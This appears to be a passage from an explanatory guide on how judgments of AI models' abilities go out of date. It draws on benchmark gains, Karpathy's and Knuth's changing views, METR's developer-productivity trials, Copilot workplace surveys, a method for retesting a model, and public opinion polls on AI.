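AI models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines, have risen quickly. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who correctly concluded in early 2025 that AI models failed nearly all such questions would be badly wrong to believe the same of the leading models 22 months later.

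The two scores come from different test conditions, so not all of the 66-point rise reflects improvement in the models themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, which probably account for some of its advantage. Phan and colleagues had also thrown out questions that leading models of the time could answer, which made a low starting score almost certain. The later score is still the relevant one for a user who has the tools.

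Karpathy had changed his mind a few months before his April post. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that people weren't using agents as they would an employee because "they just don't work", and that fixing this would take about a decade. He had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show how to build a simple version of ChatGPT. He said agents had been "not net useful" for most of it. They kept trying to replace a routine he had written with the standard one, used outdated functions and added needless complexity. But he found them useful for routine code and for translating one component into a programming language he knew less well.

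The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported a very different account from Karpathy in January 2026. He had done about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents in November, and the reverse in December. In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Karpathy did reverse his view, but less completely than it seems. Willison (2025) noticed that in the October interview Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern. A programmer could think that agents write good code but can't yet replace a colleague. Karpathy's remarks about nanochat are a better comparison with his later ones, but nanochat was unusually intricate code, and he didn't report giving the newer agents the same work. In January he still saw "subtle conceptual errors"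 and advised people with important code to watch the models "like a hawk".

Careful measurements go out of date as well. In July 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* recounts that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. In a follow-up, METR estimated that returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster. These estimates are weak, partly because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refused probably gained the most from AI, so the follow-up may understate the benefit.

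People with long experience may be slower to adjust. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in December 2025 that new colleagues, even recent graduates, could use the company's model most effectively because they lacked "legacy memories formed when using old models" (quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*). He said readjusting every month or two took real mental effort. Cherny has an interest in persuading people that the model has improved, and he gave no measurements, but anchoring would produce the pattern he describes.

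### Donald Knuth, 2023 and 2026

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, first tested ChatGPT in April 2023. He wrote 20 questions before seeing any answers, and a graduate student put them to the model (Knuth, 2023). One was where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan. His father had typed the same question to ELIZA in 1968, and it had replied "Why do you ask?" ChatGPT named Kagoshima, which is too far north for that ever to happen. It also gave a confident and almost completely wrong account of how many chapters a Leon Uris novel has. When asked for a sentence made only of five-letter words, it wrote one in which five of the eight words had five letters.

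Knuth found the answers extremely impressive and admired the prose, but he decided to leave such research to others and work on ideas that were "authentic and trustworthy". He knew that the student had used a weaker model than GPT-4. The following month, Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research, gave GPT-4 a programming question from Knuth, and Knuth called the response amazing.

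In February 2026 Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem starts with a network of m³ points, each with three arrows leaving it. The task is to divide all the arrows into three loops that each visit every point exactly once, using a method that works for every m greater than 2. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave Claude the problem and coached it to keep notes. After about an hour and 31 rounds of exploration, Claude produced a program for odd values of m. Stappers checked it for every odd value from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof. Knuth (2026) wrote in *Claude's Cycles*, "It seems that I'll have to revise my opinions" about generative AI.

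Claude got stuck on even values, and by the end of that attempt it could no longer write and run its own programs correctly. In early March Knuth's note still listed the even case as open, but he had to revise it within days. He reported in a later version that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex had written a program that worked for every even value another friend tried, starting from 8, and that the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro had then written a 14-page proof that it always works. If a reader had concluded from the first version that AI couldn't solve the even case, that conclusion would have been out of date in about a week.

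Knuth had good reason to change his mind, but his two experiences don't measure how much models improved on any one task. In 2023 he asked mainly for trivia, wordplay and opinions, and ChatGPT answered each question once. In 2026 Claude worked on a mathematical problem for an hour, could run programs, and had someone to restart it after errors, so both of Karpathy's causes contributed to the difference. Anyone who wants a closer comparison could ask a newer model the same 20 questions, although Knuth published the correct answers to several and the model may have learned them in training.

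### Recording the version and setting an expiry date

The sheet from a first session already lists the version, mode and tools. To be of use later, it also needs the date, the tier and an expiry date. For example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and result | Reconciled 4 of 10 pairs of spreadsheets correctly |
| Model | Exact name and version from the app's menu |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
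| Tier | Free, all tasks within the message limit |
| Tools | File upload on, ability to run code off |
| Settings | Standard mode, no extra reasoning time, one attempt per task |
| Expires | 5 March 2027, or when the company changes the model |

The menu and the company's documentation are better sources for the model's name than the model itself. Asking the model can provide a clue, as it did for Willison, but models sometimes give wrong answers about themselves. If the app doesn't show a name, a tester can write down the product and mode, and treat the result as a judgment of that product on that day.

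No study establishes how long a judgment of a model should last. Three months is a reasonable default when models can change so much in a few weeks, and a month may be better for programming or mathematics. "It can't do this" should usually expire sooner than "it can", because new versions add abilities more often than they lose them. But a favourable judgment can expire too, such as when a company withdraws a model or an employee loses access to the paid tier.

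An expired judgment may still be true. If a model succeeded four times in ten three months ago, that result is still a sensible starting guess. But until you run the tasks again, it warrants less confidence and is too uncertain to repeat to others as a current fact.

The same entries are useful as questions when someone else offers an opinion. Someone who says "I tried it and it was useless" may have used a free model from 2024, while someone who says "It does my job for me" may be using an expensive agent with access to a company's files. A relative who takes the second remark as a recommendation and asks a free voice app about their taxes will be using something much weaker.

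## Judging again after the novelty has worn off

An opinion of a model can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the person using it changes. In the first week, a user may be curious and patient, or may still be learning to write a usable prompt. Two months later, the user is probably less curious and patient and better at writing prompts, and so may rate the same model quite differently.

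### Why newness can raise or lower a rating

*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) summarises psychological research on why people tend to rate new tools highly. An unfamiliar challenge causes some stress, which makes people concentrate harder, tolerate more errors while they learn, and expect less. As a result, they think the tool performed better. Concentration can also improve the results themselves, because a carefully described task often gets a better answer. A falling rating may therefore reflect real failures caused by the user's own shortcuts.

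Beginners may also rate a tool lower because they get less out of it than experienced users do. In the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025), one employee compared learning to write prompts to learning a new language. A Microsoft representative told the Treasury that people take up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot, the company's AI assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs. Microsoft also recommends waiting two to three months before measuring its effect. The company had a commercial reason to ask for patience, but a rating given after one afternoon still partly reflects the user's inexperience.

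Interest in chatbots and robots can fade quickly. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which people working with a chatbot lost interest in the task after the second session, compared with people who had a human partner. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week study by Croes and Antheunis in which people came to like a chatbot less and told it less about themselves. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) reviews similar results with children, who responded less to robot tutors over repeated sessions and grew bored with robots at school. These studies measured interest and liking, and a child who is bored with a robot may still judge correctly how well it teaches.

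Familiarity can both help and hinder the same activity. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant understood the exercises better as the sessions went on. Another felt better prepared but reflected less, because the robot had become predictable.

A change in average ratings can reflect both fading novelty and learning, and the loss of people who stop using the model can hide both effects. Suppose 60 users rate a model 8 out of 10 on the first day and 40 rate it 5.5, for an average of 7. If the 40 then stop using it and the other 60 lower their ratings to 7.5, the average still rises from 7 to 7.5. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each person's later rating with their earlier one, and by reporting how the people who left had first rated the model.

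Researchers can separate the effect of novelty from other changes over a few months by staggering when people start. For example, half the staff, chosen at random, get the tool in January and the other half get it in March. In March both groups use the same version during the same season, but one has had two months of practice. If everyone also completes the same scored tasks, researchers can use the scores to check whether practice improved results. A difference in ratings that the scores don't explain may be due to novelty. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether the tool caused a change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* makes this point about a four-week study of ChatGPT users, whose reported loneliness might have fallen even without ChatGPT.

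### Three weeks with a writing tool

Long and colleagues tested whether people would still value an AI writing tool once they knew it well. They recruited computer scientists, mostly PhD students, who wanted to explain their research on social media. Twelve completed the study, and one left after the first day for personal reasons. Those who finished used the tool in ten sessions over three weeks, writing the opening post of a thread on a technical topic in each session. The tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and divided the job into seven steps, from finding an everyday example to editing the final text.

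In interviews after the seventh and tenth sessions, participants said when they had come to understand the tool fully. Eleven named a session, the fourth on average, and one said they never had. Average ratings of the tool's usefulness rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 after it. Long and colleagues conclude that there was no novelty effect.

The rise is good evidence that usefulness didn't collapse, but it may overstate the improvement. Participants decided in retrospect when they had become familiar with the tool, and they may well have picked a session that went well. The researchers also counted as "before" all ten sessions of the one participant who never became familiar with it. His theoretical topics suited the tool badly, so any low ratings he gave would have lowered only the "before" average. Grouping ratings by date avoids both problems and gives a smaller rise, from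 5.82 in the first session to 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third.

A net rise doesn't rule out a novelty effect either. If fading excitement lowered ratings by 0.3 points while practice raised them by 0.6, the average would still go up. The details do suggest learning, since ratings of the seven steps didn't change significantly, while the rating for being able to edit the prompts rose from 5.07 to 5.87. Participants had learned to add definitions, ask for a different style, or request 20 examples when the tool offered five.

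They also thought their writing had improved, judging 68% of their early posts and 86% of their later ones to be free of factual errors, bias and other risks. But nobody else scored the posts. Over time, some participants edited and checked facts more, while six became less involved after finding the tool reliable. A person who checks less will find fewer errors even if there are just as many.

### Staff surveyed before and after using Copilot

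Opinions fell much further in the Australian Treasury. Its Copilot trial ran for 14 weeks from May 2024 with 218 staff, and the evaluators could match 100 people's answers from before and after the trial.

| Feeling about using Copilot at the Treasury | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 43% | 19% |
| Slightly positive | 40% | 39% |
| Neutral | 17% | 21% |
| Slightly or very negative | 0% | 21% |

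Before the trial, only 6% of these staff expected help with a quarter or less of their weekly work. Afterwards, 59% said they had received only that much help. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the earlier question was about "automation" in general and the later one was about Copilot.

These answers compare expectations with experience, so they can't show how much opinions changed between the first week of use and the last. Shorter surveys during the trial give a rough idea. The share of respondents who used Copilot less than once a week, or never, rose from 24% in the second of these surveys to 40% in the fifth. But each survey had only about 60 to 130 respondents, and different people answered each time. In every survey, roughly a quarter to a third said they used it at least four times a week, so a minority apparently kept up the habit.

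The staff had reasons for disappointment besides fading novelty. The Treasury's security settings restricted what Copilot could do, it worked worse than AI products some staff had used elsewhere, and it sometimes invented information. One participant wrote that "initial enthusiasm faded quickly" because the outputs needed so much editing.

The wider Australian government trial, which ran from January to June 2024, had a different result. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, 77% of 330 matched staff were optimistic about Copilot overall after using it, slightly more than before, but their opinion of most specific benefits fell. Belief that Copilot would reduce the number of meetings they attended fell by 54%, and belief that it would reduce time spent on email fell by 32%.

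Dropout may explain some of the difference from the Treasury. The 330 matched staff were about a fifth of the 1,556 who answered the first survey, while the Treasury matched about two thirds. The Treasury's evaluators suspected that people with bad experiences had stopped answering. If the same happened across the government, its matched group would look happier than users as a whole. Some occasional users there had stopped using Copilot after a poor first experience.

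The surveys also cover different versions of Copilot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* counts 60 updates during the trial, which agencies adopted at different times or not at all. It also shows that agencies began receiving licences on 1 January but the "pre-use" survey didn't open until 29 February, so some respondents may already have tried Copilot.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a comparison group instead. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without Copilot in a trial that ran from October 2024 to March 2025. On seven-point scales, the evaluators estimated that Copilot raised job satisfaction by 0.56 points and perceived quality of work by 0.49, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. The comparison accounts for events that affected all staff, such as a busy winter. But the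 department hadn't allocated licences at random or surveyed people beforehand, so the users may have been more satisfied from the start.

None of these surveys measured how much work people completed. In another British pilot, at the Department for Business and Trade, 72% of users were satisfied, but the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. A rating that stays high for months therefore doesn't prove that the tool saves time.

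### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial, cited earlier as a measurement that went out of date, also tested whether experience corrects a mistaken impression (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

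The researchers calculated the effect of AI as

(average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the measured effect correspond to these times with AI allowed:

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 61 |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting | 62 |
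| The programmers, before the tasks | 76 |
| The programmers, after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated a 20% cut, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. The outside experts, who had detailed information about the study, predicted savings of 38% to 39%. The raw increase in time was 34%, but the tasks that the coin assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for this.

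Weeks of experience thus moved the programmers' estimate only 4 points towards a result that was 43 points away. The two estimates aren't perfectly comparable, since the programmers forecast each task separately but gave a single overall figure at the end. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so the programmers weren't bad at judging time in general.

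One likely reason the programmers learned so little from experience is that none of them did the same task both with and without AI. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI never learns that it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes without it. In the trivia experiment described earlier, by contrast, people learned the true scores after every round and corrected much of their error. Some of the programmers also found working with AI less tiring, which could have made the time seem shorter. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI-assisted code editor that the researchers had provided, so they may have valued it for something other than speed.

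The measured slowdown did not clearly change over programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks didn't change the result much either. The one programmer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, however, a second programmer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. He had been slower with AI, and averaging the two programmers would reduce the apparent gain, the only sign of a learning effect, to roughly zero.

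### Newer tools and newer estimates

Most of the programmers in the 2025 study that found a slowdown used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, so the result does not describe current tools. They also worked on large projects that they already knew extremely well. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

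The estimates mentioned earlier, which METR (2026) published in February, were changes in task time of −18% for the original programmers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the measurements alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, partly because some programmers refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of programmers also said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much by hand.

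Withheld tasks can bias the estimate. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so the true saving is 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the programmer withholds 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 10 hours in 80, or 12.5%. If the programmer withholds all 40, the measured saving is zero.

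Self-reports are much more favourable. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may quickly build an elaborate data display that the project barely needs.

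The survey's median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is a recollection of the period when METR measured a slowdown. Both findings could be correct, since they involve different people, work and measures, but respondents may also have overestimated how much AI helped them in 2025.

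METR gives other reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Its own staff reported lower gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. They could see the public work of only two, and were confident that both had overstated the change. People who used AI more reported larger gains. This may be because practice helped them or because people who benefit from AI use it more.

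METR said the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same people on the same measure. It is therefore unclear whether users of current tools still misjudge their speed, or by how much. The tools could have improved enough that users who believe they save a lot of time are now roughly right.

### Has the model got worse?

Weeks after a launch, users often complain that a model has got worse, and sometimes they are right. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported poorer answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the problem at first looked like normal variation but was caused by three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

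The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose poorer responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's dates for two faults. One affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. The other affected some requests from 26 August to 5 September.

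The faults were intermittent, so two colleagues could have used the same model on the same afternoon and disagreed about it while both describing their results accurately. Even in the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, InfoQ reported.

A model can also seem to get worse when it hasn't changed. Someone who had good luck at first will probably be disappointed later. The newcomer in the earlier example, who saw nine successes in ten from a model with a true rate of 65%, can expect only 6.5 in the next ten. Users may also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks grows from a fifth to a half, its overall success rate falls from 86% to about 73%. A user whose excitement has faded may then remember the failures more than the successes.

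A fixed test set can separate these explanations from a real fault. The tester saves a set of tasks with their exact prompts and files, runs them early on, and runs them again when the model seems worse, scoring both runs against the same written standard. If the scores stay about the same, the model probably hasn't become worse at that kind of work, even if users feel it has. If they fall sharply, the company may have changed the model or its settings, or there may be a fault.

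Scores also vary by chance, so the tester should look at the tasks whose result changed. Suppose a model solved 32 of 40 tasks in the first run and 22 in the second. Two tasks went from failure to success and 12 went from success to failure. If the model were unchanged, each of those 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that at least 12 of them would go in the same direction is

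2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

That is good evidence of a real decline. If five tasks had improved and nine had got worse, the same calculation would give about 42%, which is no reason for alarm.

A small test set can miss an intermittent fault. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, a test of ten requests will miss it 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). If it affects 1%, the test will miss it 90% of the time. A good score one morning therefore doesn't refute a colleague's complaint about the night before, and a tester who suspects such a fault should repeat the set over several days and at different hours.

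### A retest schedule

A user who did the ten tasks in the first session can repeat them after two weeks and again after two months. These two rounds are enough to catch most of the changes described here. By two weeks, most participants in the study by Long and colleagues felt they understood their tool. Two months is the shortest wait Microsoft recommends, and it falls before the three-month expiry date suggested earlier for a judgment.

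| Round | What to run |
|---|---|
| Day 1 (for example, 5 December) | The ten tasks, three times each, in new conversations. Save every prompt, file and answer. |
| Two weeks (19 December) | The same tasks with the saved prompts, three times each. Then the same tasks with the prompts you would write now. |
| Two months (5 February) | Both sets again, plus ten new tasks of the same kinds. |

The saved prompts show whether the model has changed, and the rewritten ones show whether you have learned to use it better. The new tasks are included because you may have gradually fitted your prompts to the old tasks. If the product can remember earlier conversations, it is best to switch that off for all three rounds. If the company has replaced the model in the meantime, the test needs to start again from day 1 with the new one.

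Evaluators should score each answer by whether it met the standard they wrote down before the first round. A score for how pleasant or impressive an answer felt would bring back the novelty effect. Ideally, evaluators would mix the answers from different rounds, remove the dates and ask someone else to mark them. They can still record their enthusiasm out of ten in a separate column.

Suppose the model got 18 of its 30 attempts right on day 1, and you gave your enthusiasm a nine. The results after two months might look like one of these:

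| Saved prompts | Rewritten prompts | Enthusiasm | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 9 | You have learned to write better prompts |
| 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 5 | The model, its settings or the service has changed |
| 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 5 | The novelty has faded, or your other work has become harder |

Success rates don't measure whether the model saves time. A user can test this by listing some ordinary tasks, estimating how long each will take without AI, and only then flipping a coin for each one to decide whether to use the model. The user then times every task from start to finish, including checking and corrections, and doesn't drop the ones assigned to be done by hand. A dozen tasks will reveal only a very large difference. METR's 2025 trial used 246, and its confidence interval still ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown.

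## Reading public surveys taken around chatbot releases

Pollsters sometimes try to measure how a country's view of AI has changed by surveying different samples of people before and after a famous release. The difference between the results usually doesn't show what the public learned from encountering the new model. Most of these polls didn't include questions about what people thought AI could do, and the results of those that did usually can't show what changed people's minds.

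### What a question has to ask

A question measures perceived capability if it specifies a task, a standard of success and a date, and asks whether or how often AI could meet that standard. "Can AI today summarise a contract as well as a paralegal?" is one such question. A question that also specified the model version and asked for a percentage would be better, because researchers could compare the answers with the model's measured success rate.

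Polls more often ask about concern. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was rising among young adults, who worried that it would take jobs. People who expect AI to take their job probably think it is good at the work. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center described fears that AI will weaken human abilities and that nobody can control it. These fears also suggest a high opinion of what AI can do. Rising concern may therefore be a sign that people think AI is more capable, and is not evidence that they think it is less capable.

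Comfort with AI is also different from belief in its capability. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. A patient could believe that a model reads scans better than most radiologists and still want a doctor to make the decision.

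Anthropic asked about both capability and preference in its Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. According to OraCore's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75% judged AI to be as good as or better than humans at research, and 44% said the same of service and support. Yet even where people rated AI highly, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Someone who had asked only about preference might have concluded that these people thought AI was useless. The capability question is also imprecise, since respondents could take "humans" to mean professors or first-year students.

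Some survey questions assume an answer about AI's capability. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll that had people choose between two statements. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% chose the one that it will let us find greater purpose by freeing us from most routine tasks. Someone who thinks AI can't do most tasks had no suitable answer.

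### The AIMS survey before and after ChatGPT

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is unusual because it included many of the same questions about AI before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a first wave of 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 and a second of 1,169 in April and May 2023. A supplement with different questions had 1,099 respondents between May and July 2023. The researchers matched each sample to the adult population on characteristics such as age, income and education, and excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave.

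| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs think analytically (average, 0 to 100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| AIs are rational (average, 0 to 100) | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| AIs experience emotions (average, 0 to 100) | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| AIs have feelings (average, 0 to 100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| AIs may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| AIs may be harmful to me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

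The first four rows measure attributed mind, and the last three measure perceived threat. Anthis and colleagues found all seven increases statistically significant. The 4.4-point rise in analytical thinking is clear, with a margin of error of about ±2 points based on the published standard errors. The 2.5-point rise in emotions has a margin of about ±2.5, so chance could nearly explain it, although the researchers' regression gives much stronger evidence for it. Other measures of attributed mind did not change significantly. In 2023, 18.8% of people said that some existing AI was sentient (able to have good and bad experiences), 42.2% said none was, and 39.0% weren't sure.

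Of these questions, the one about analytical thinking comes closest to capability, but it doesn't specify a task. The survey's definition of "robots/AIs" also included robots and even virtual copies of human brains that might exist in the future, so respondents weren't necessarily thinking of a chatbot. In the supplement, which was about current large language models instead, the average for analytical thinking was 57.7. Naming the kind of system was thus associated with a 9-point difference, about twice the change between 2021 and 2023.

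The survey also asked when people expected more advanced AI. In the main 2023 wave, the median estimate was that sentient AI was five years away. 20.0% of people said it already existed, and 10.0% said it never would exist. People expected it significantly sooner than in 2021, but this was the only question whose wording had changed, so Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

In the supplement, the median answer, excluding "never", was two years for artificial general intelligence and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers often use the first two terms for nearly the same thing, and superintelligence for something well beyond both. The survey didn't define the terms, and the answers suggest that many people were guessing at their meaning. The two-year median would have supported the headline "The public expects general AI within two years", but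 it reflected a reaction to a phrase more than a forecast of what machines would be able to do.

### Pew's polls from 2021 to 2026

In November 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by August 2023. It has stayed at about half since then.

Few people had used ChatGPT during most of that rise. In March 2023, 58% of adults had heard of it but only 14% had used it, according to Pew. Use then grew while concern stayed roughly level. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports Pew's figures for chatbot use, which were 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. If trying a chatbot were the main reason concern rose or fell, concern should have changed most in the later period.

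The public's expectations of AI's effect on society hardly changed as use grew. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) describes Pew Research Center's 2024 survey as covering 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. In that survey, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to KIRO 7, and about twice as many expected a negative one. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 16% expected a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one.

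If a quarter of the people who took up chatbots between the two surveys had come to expect a positive effect on society, and nobody else had changed their mind, the 16-point rise in use would have raised the positive share by 4 points, from 17% to 21%. The share didn't rise at all, so either first use made few people optimistic about society or something else offset the increase. In either case, we still don't know what the new users thought chatbots could do, because a person can be delighted with a model's spreadsheets and still expect it to damage society.

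The same limit applies to the gap between experts and the public. According to Stanford HAI (2026), 73% of experts and 23% of the public in the 2024 data expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. These answers combine a judgment of capability with predictions about employers, hospitals and governments. An expert and a nurse could agree on how well a model reads X-rays but disagree about whether hospitals will use it to improve care or to cut staff.

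Pew's questions to people who never use chatbots come closer to measuring the effects of first exposure. Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) reported in *Why don't people use chatbots?* that about half of adults were in this group in February 2026, and that most of them were uninterested and had no plans to start soon. The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of non-users cited lack of interest. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about five possible reasons and found that worries about privacy and accuracy were also common.

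Of these reasons, only accuracy clearly involves a judgment of capability. Since these people say they never use chatbots, they probably based that judgment largely on other people's accounts, screenshots or AI text they saw elsewhere. They may be right that chatbots make mistakes, but Pew didn't ask how many mistakes they expected. Lack of interest is even harder to interpret, because a retired carpenter, for example, may think a chatbot could write excellent business reports but not need any written.

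### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

Anthropic published a much more useful comparison in October 2026, *The AI expectations gap*, in which Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions. According to 박정환's detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), they surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August.

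Survey respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents were told to consider only what was technically possible, not whether companies would use it, so their answers are judgments of capability. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but differed greatly about the future.

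| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

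The first three rows suggest that the gap is mainly in how fast people expect AI to improve. Two people can agree that AI now succeeds at half the tasks of some kind. If one expects that success rate to rise by 2 percentage points a year and the other by 10, they will predict rates of 58% and 90% in four years.

First exposure could contribute to this kind of disagreement even if people judge current models accurately. Someone who has used only one model knows roughly how good it is but has no experience of how fast models improve. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, use successive versions, often for the same work. Sacher and colleagues also think the two groups differ in their experience of AI's capabilities, because both drew similar conclusions about unemployment from a given amount of automation.

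There are other explanations. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and once there they have a financial interest in believing that progress will be rapid. They may also know about models their company hasn't released. A survey at one point in time can't separate these causes, and none of them shows which group is right about 2030.

The last row of the table complicates the claim that the groups agree about the present, because groups can agree that AI can do a task and still disagree about how much it helps. Employees reported much larger current time savings from AI than the adults did. They may use stronger models than the adults, many of whom have probably used only a free tier, or they may do work that suits AI better. They may also be overestimating their savings, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

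Agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either was accurate, because the researchers compared them with each other and not with measured performance on the eight tasks. Both groups could have been wrong in the same direction. Similar percentages can also hide individual errors, for example if half the adults rate AI far too high and the other half far too low.

The size of the gap depends partly on how "don't know" answers are counted. Between 12% and 21% of adults gave that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of each percentage. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Of the adults who gave an opinion, 39% expected the Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If unsure adults were counted too, that share would fall to between about 31% and 34%, and the gap would be somewhat larger because it would include people with no opinion.

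Expectations can also change quickly. When the polling company Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in September 2026, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August, according to the Korean summary. This was the largest change on any item. It may reflect news about AI or a somewhat different set of respondents, and we can't tell which from the two percentages.

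### Why before-and-after polls can't isolate first use

A difference between two polls can reflect several changes at once. Some people used a model for the first time between the polls, which may have changed their opinions. Nearly everyone also heard news about AI. The second sample may have contained different kinds of people, or the pollster may have changed the question.

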